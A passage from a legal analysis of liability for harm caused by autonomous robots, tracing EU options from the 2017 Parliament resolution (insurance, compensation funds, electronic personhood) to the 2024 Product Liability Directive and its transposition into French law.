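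Limiting the producer's exposure also weakens its incentive to make robots safer. Suppose one robot in a thousand will cause such an injury, and an extra sensor costing €20 per robot would halve the risk. A producer who pays for all the harm expects accidents to cost €100 per robot without the sensor and €50 with it, so the sensor is worth fitting. If its exposure stops at €30,000 per accident, the expected cost falls only from €30 to €15, and the sensor costs more than it saves. If the owner supplies the money, the producer saves nothing directly by fitting the sensor. Buyers might pay extra for a safer robot because they or their insurers would lose less, but again only up to €15. The child, who was not a customer, bears the remaining €70,000.

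Making the producer fund the robot is therefore not enough by itself. If the producer pays a fixed, non-refundable fee, an accident costs it nothing more, so it has no financial reason to pay for the sensor unless the fee is lower for safer models. If the producer had €100,000 of its own money at stake in each robot, it would have the full incentive to prevent this accident, but less than the full incentive to prevent one that did €1 million of harm.

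Paragraph 59(f) does not settle which row Parliament had in mind. Point (c) is closer to a shield, since it keeps the draft's limited liability for those who pay into a fund and extends it to those who jointly take out insurance. But in paragraph 52, Parliament kept the rule on full damages that Nevejans had supported in the draft. That rule would prevent the law from capping the child's claim at €30,000 just because a robot had hurt her. If the robot had only €30,000, though, a judgment for €100,000 would still leave her €70,000 short. The 1985 product liability directive would also have stayed in force unless legislators changed it, so the parents could probably still have sued the producer for a defect. To create the shield, legislators would have had to make a further decision to remove that claim.

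Existing law leaves the child with nothing if her parents cannot prove a defect and the robot had no keeper. This is the best case for electronic personhood, because a strictly liable electronic person would pay her €30,000. But an insurance policy that paid whenever the robot injured someone would give her the same €30,000, or the whole €100,000 if the law required that much cover, without making the robot a legal person.

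## 2017 to 2026: insurance, compensation funds and new EU liability law

Electronic personhood was the last of six options in paragraph 59 of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The other five were ways of having money ready for victims while the robot remained a thing:

- (a) Producers or owners of certain categories of robot would have to insure against the damage their robots might cause, as car owners do.
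- (b) A compensation fund would pay when no insurance covered the damage.
- (c) A manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into a fund, or took out insurance jointly with others, would have limited liability in return.
- (d) Legislators would choose between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot, and between a single fee when the robot went on the market and regular payments during its life.
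- (e) Each robot would have a number in an EU register, where anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the contributors and the limits on liability for property damage.

With the general fund option in (d), makers of robot vacuum cleaners would help pay for accidents involving delivery robots. A separate fund for each category would avoid this, but one bad accident could empty a small fund.

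In 2016, Nevejans stated her preference for insurance and compensation funds over personhood for robots in one sentence, without discussing each option. Points (b) and (c) are hard to reconcile with the rest of her study.

In Delvaux's draft, the fund in (b) would also have handled investments, donations and payments for the robot's services. A robot with earnings and a fund to keep them in would be close to an electronic person. On the same page as her endorsement, Nevejans listed pay among the rights she thought absurd to give a robot. Parliament deleted these financial operations, but in the English text the fund still serves "not only" to guarantee compensation, with no second purpose given.

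### Limited liability and full damages

Point (c) looks like the more serious problem, because capping contributors' liability seems to conflict with the draft's rule on full damages, a rule Nevejans fully supported.

The draft's wording removes most of the conflict. Delvaux's version of (c) capped only claims for damage to property, and her rule on full damages applied only "in cases other than those of damage to property". Suppose a robot starts a fire that burns a neighbour's hand and destroys his kitchen. The injury is valued at €20,000, the kitchen at €80,000, and the fund holds €30,000. The neighbour could claim the full €20,000 for his hand, but no more than €30,000 for the kitchen. If the producer was to blame for the fire, the cap would spare it the other €50,000, so the draft did partly shield producers from claims for property damage.

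Nevejans restated the rule in her own words without the exception for property damage. She wrote that a robot's involvement should not be a pretext for reducing the victim's compensation or limiting the recoverable losses. Read literally, that also rules out the cap on compensation for the kitchen, although she may have been summarising loosely.

The adopted text is less clear than the draft because Parliament removed the words that confined the cap in (c) to property. Paragraph 52 still protects full damages outside property cases, and (e) still mentions limits only for property damage, so (c) is still better read as covering only property damage. But a manufacturer could read (c) on its own as a general limit on liability in exchange for a contribution, the kind of relief Nevejans feared personhood would bring. In her July 2017 slides, Nevejans concluded that a compensation fund or a specific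 insurance scheme was possible for autonomous robots. Her conclusion did not mention limited liability.

### The road-accident model

A duty to insure does not by itself determine who is liable, and ordinary liability insurance pays only if the policyholder owes compensation. If the producer holds the policy, the injured child's parents must still prove a defect. If the owner holds it, they may have to argue about whether he was the robot's keeper.

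France avoids this problem in road accidents. Under a law of 5 July 1985, the driver or keeper of a vehicle involved in an accident must compensate an injured pedestrian, and cannot avoid liability by pleading *force majeure* or blaming a third party. A pedestrian under 16 is compensated for her injuries even if she was careless, unless she deliberately sought the harm. Insurance is compulsory, and a guarantee fund pays if the driver is uninsured or cannot be traced.

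In her 2017 article, Nevejans considered copying this system for all autonomous robots. If a robot was involved in an accident that harmed a third party, its user would have to compensate the victim, and a new type of insurance would cover the user. She recognised that this would protect victims very well, even when the robot had malfunctioned. In the living-room case, the parents would need to show little more than that the robot ran over the child's hand. It would not matter who had trained the robot or whether its owner was in control.

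Nevejans still preferred to extend the existing rules on things and animals, because the road-accident model would be much more burdensome and many autonomous robots did not justify it. That is convincing for a robot vacuum cleaner if each one needs its own policy, which might well cost more to run than the accidents it covered. The argument is weaker if people's existing policies can cover robots. Most French home insurance includes the household's civil liability, so legislators could require those policies to include robots.

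Limiting the scheme to the more dangerous robots would bring back the classification disputes that Nevejans warned of in 2016, but the register in (e) could prevent many of them. If legislators listed the categories in advance and each robot in them had a number, a judge could check the number instead of asking an expert how autonomous the robot was.

Nevejans also said in her slides that even an insurance system could not replace the manufacturer's central role in keeping users safe when it puts a robot on the market. Making the market safer might therefore require a stronger responsibility for the manufacturer or designer, "au moins morale" (at least moral). This qualification weakens her point, because moral responsibility alone does not compensate victims and gives a careless producer little reason to change.

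A right of recourse would do more, by letting the owner's insurer pay the victim and then recover the money from the producer if the robot was defective. An injured child could receive €100,000 without waiting for the technical dispute to be resolved, and the producer would still bear the cost of its defects. The insurer is also better placed than a family to prove a defect, since it can hire engineers and may have seen the same fault in other claims.

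### The insurers' objection

On the day Parliament adopted the resolution, Nicolas Jeanmart of Insurance Europe, the federation of European insurers, criticised a "blanket compulsory insurance scheme" for producers, as reported in EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017). He argued that compulsory insurance works only where insurers have enough claims data, fairly standard products and ample capacity to carry the risk, and that robotics met none of these conditions. Insurers would have to charge for their uncertainty, and the high premiums might keep innovative producers out of the market.

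The word "blanket" describes only part of the resolution. In paragraph 59(a), Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance "where relevant and necessary for specific categories of robots", a phrase that was not in Delvaux's draft. But in the annex, Parliament stated that an obligatory scheme should be established, without limiting it to certain categories.

The argument about data was reasonable in 2017, when few autonomous robots had been in homes long enough to produce claims. But it better supports introducing compulsory insurance first for the categories insurers understand best than never introducing it. The insurers' opposition is more credible because they could have gained from a rule that forced people to buy their products. However, compulsory schemes also often restrict an insurer's freedom to turn customers away or set its own terms, which gave insurers a reason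 to oppose the rule.

Jeanmart objected to compensation funds because of moral hazard. If taxpayers or the whole industry finance the fund, a producer may feel less responsible for accidents and lower its safety standards. Nevejans accepted a fund in the same slides in which she quoted the European Economic and Social Committee's moral-hazard argument against electronic personhood. Accepting a fund is compatible with concern about moral hazard if the fund pays only when nobody else can and can reclaim the money from a producer at fault. Deductibles serve a similar purpose in insurance by making the policyholder pay the first part of each claim.

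### Proposals to make the operator pay

The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. An expert group it had set up reported in November 2019 that machines did not need legal personality, because the law could attribute the harm they caused to existing people or organisations. The group added that an electronic person would need assets to pay victims, and that this would in effect cap liability. The group's argument supports Nevejans's warning about producers, though it is more direct than hers.

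The experts proposed strict liability for the operator, meaning whoever controls the risk of using the technology and benefits from its use. This might be the user, or a company in the background that keeps updating the system and determines what it can do. If there were several operators, the one with the most control over the risk would be liable. The proposal helps with the case Nevejans had left open, in which the family and the producer blame each other for what the robot has learned.

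But the experts wanted this rule mainly for machines that move in public spaces and can cause serious harm, such as vehicles and drones. They did not think it normally suited household appliances, so a home robot would probably not be covered. For the more dangerous technologies, they also suggested compulsory liability insurance, with funds to help victims who could not otherwise collect what they were owed. The producer would remain strictly liable for defects alongside the operator, even for defects that appeared after the sale if the producer still controlled updates. It would also lose the development-risk defence.

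In October 2020 Parliament adopted a resolution with a draft regulation along the same lines. Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. They could rely on *force majeure* as a defence, but could not avoid liability by arguing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Operators of other AI systems would be liable unless they proved that they were not at fault. Parliament also stated that AI systems have no legal personality, moving away from the option it had asked the Commission to study in 2017.

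Parliament moved away from Nevejans's position on damages. The draft regulation capped the high-risk operator's liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. If a delivery robot left a child needing €3 million of lifelong care, the operator and its insurer would owe no more than €2 million. The parents could still sue the producer, but they would have to prove a defect. The cap is harder to reconcile with her position than (c) was, because it covered personal injury and applied only because an AI system had caused the injury.

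Nevejans's study, article and open letter predate all these proposals, so one can compare the proposals only with what she wrote up to 2018. Her division of liability between producer and user required a court to find the source of the harm first. Making the operator liable tells the victim sooner who is liable. In many cases the same people would be liable under both approaches, since the user resembles a keeper under French law and the company in the background will often be the producer.

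### What the EU enacted

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives, one to replace the 1985 product liability rules and one to make it easier to prove fault when an AI system causes harm. Only the first became law, as the European Union's *Directive (UE) 2024/2853 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024). It applies to products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux* (2024). Older products stay under the 1985 Directive, so for years two robots of the same model may fall under different rules.

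The 2024 Directive expressly treats software as a product. Nevejans had already interpreted French law that way in 2017, but victims no longer have to argue this. A company that sells navigation software separately can be liable as its producer. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist publishes a free application and a robot's buyer installs it, the hobbyist is not liable under the directive, whereas in 2016 Nevejans would in principle have held the application's programmer liable. If a manufacturer builds the same software into its robot, the manufacturer is liable for the software's defects.

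When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the recitals, people can expect software to be designed to prevent dangerous behaviour, and a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This is very close to Nevejans's 2017 argument that dangerous unpredictability is itself a defect.

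The directive also limits the defence that a defect arose after the sale. A producer can no longer use it if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within its control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A producer that can still update a household robot remotely therefore cannot escape liability merely by showing that the robot learned a dangerous behaviour two years after the sale.

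Proof was the obstacle Nevejans had expected to be hardest for victims, and here the directive goes well beyond anything she proposed in her study or article. Once a claimant has made the claim plausible, a court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

- the producer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
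- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

A court must presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The producer may rebut any of these presumptions.

If the mower that crossed into the neighbour's garden were a new model bought in spring 2027, the child's parents could ask for its data instead of hoping that the producer would share it. Leaving the lawn in ordinary use looks like an obvious malfunction, and cuts are a typical result when a mower strays. The producer would therefore have to rebut the presumptions, perhaps with data showing that the owner had drawn the boundary across the neighbour's garden. The claim against the producer used to be much harder than the claim against the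 owner, but it might become almost as easy.

The household robot that has learned to pass too close to the children's rug is a harder case. It may have followed its route smoothly, without anything a court would call an obvious malfunction. The parents would probably have to rely on the rule for complex cases and persuade the judge that a defect was likely. The recitals mention machine learning as an example of complexity, which helps the parents, but judges will differ on how much evidence "likely" requires.

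The directive also keeps the development-risk defence, against the expert group's advice. A producer is not liable if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was within the producer's control. Updates can therefore extend the period in which the producer must keep up with new knowledge. As under the old rules, the outcome may depend on whether a court sees the defect in the robot's particular action or in the sale of a learning robot without firm limits. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports the second view and Nevejans's position, but a recital only guides interpretation and cannot remove a defence that the directive grants. Member States may exclude the defence for particular categories of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

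### Funds and caps after 2024

The directive contains neither a general duty to insure nor an EU compensation fund. Article 8(5) lets Member States use existing national sectoral compensation schemes, or create new ones, when victims of defective products get nothing because no one can be held liable under the directive or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. These schemes should preferably not use public money. This is a much weaker version of option (b), because no state has to create a scheme and the harm must still come from a defective product.

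EU legislators rejected the broad reading of option (c), at least for defective products. National law may not limit what a producer owes a victim under the new directive. The 1985 Directive had let states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ecus (the euro's predecessor), but the new directive removes that option. On this point EU law now agrees with the literal version of Nevejans's rule and covers property damage as well as personal injury.

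The enacted law therefore supports Nevejans's claim that legislators could adapt existing liability law without making robots legal persons. It gives much less support to the stronger claim that only modest adaptation was needed, because the new rules on evidence and control differ so much from the 1985 rules. The directive also does not help people injured by a robot that is not defective. In France, they still depend on the keeper rule, which remains subject to the doubts about control that Nevejans tried to resolve by analogy.

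### The withdrawn directive

The Commission's other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims based on fault. It would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. It would not have introduced strict liability or compulsory insurance, but it would have required the Commission to reconsider both some years later.

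The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal and formally withdrew it on 6 October (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). The EU therefore has no general liability regime specifically for AI. The withdrawal matters less for a French victim who can sue a keeper without proving fault than for victims in countries where a claim against the user depends on fault.

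In July 2025, between the announcement and the formal withdrawal, Bertolini published a second study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. He recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator and the same rules throughout the EU. People harmed by those systems would not have had to prove fault or a defect, so his plan would have helped them more than the abandoned directive. Making one operator responsible is also close to Nevejans's position in 2017, when she warned against piling up potential defendants. But people harmed by a household robot would benefit only if legislators classed it as high-risk.

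### French law at the deadline

France must write the 2024 Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Barreau de Paris' *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive* (2026) examined the planned changes in March. Houlié asked the justice minister in the National Assembly how the government intended to carry them out (*Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*). A broad bill adapting French law to EU rules on consumer affairs, health and other fields followed on 25 November, according to Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne*. If the product liability rules depend on that bill, France will almost certainly be late, because both houses would have only two weeks to pass it.

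A delay would affect robots sold from 10 December onwards. A victim cannot normally rely directly on a directive against a private company, so French judges would keep applying the current civil code, reading its articles in line with the directive as far as their wording allows. They could easily take a robot's learning into account, because the code already defines a defect by the safety people can legitimately expect. They could also infer a defect from strong circumstantial evidence, as French courts sometimes do. But they could hardly treat the directive's presumptions as binding while the code puts the burden of proof on the victim. Someone who lost a case for that reason might have a claim against the French state for transposing the directive late.
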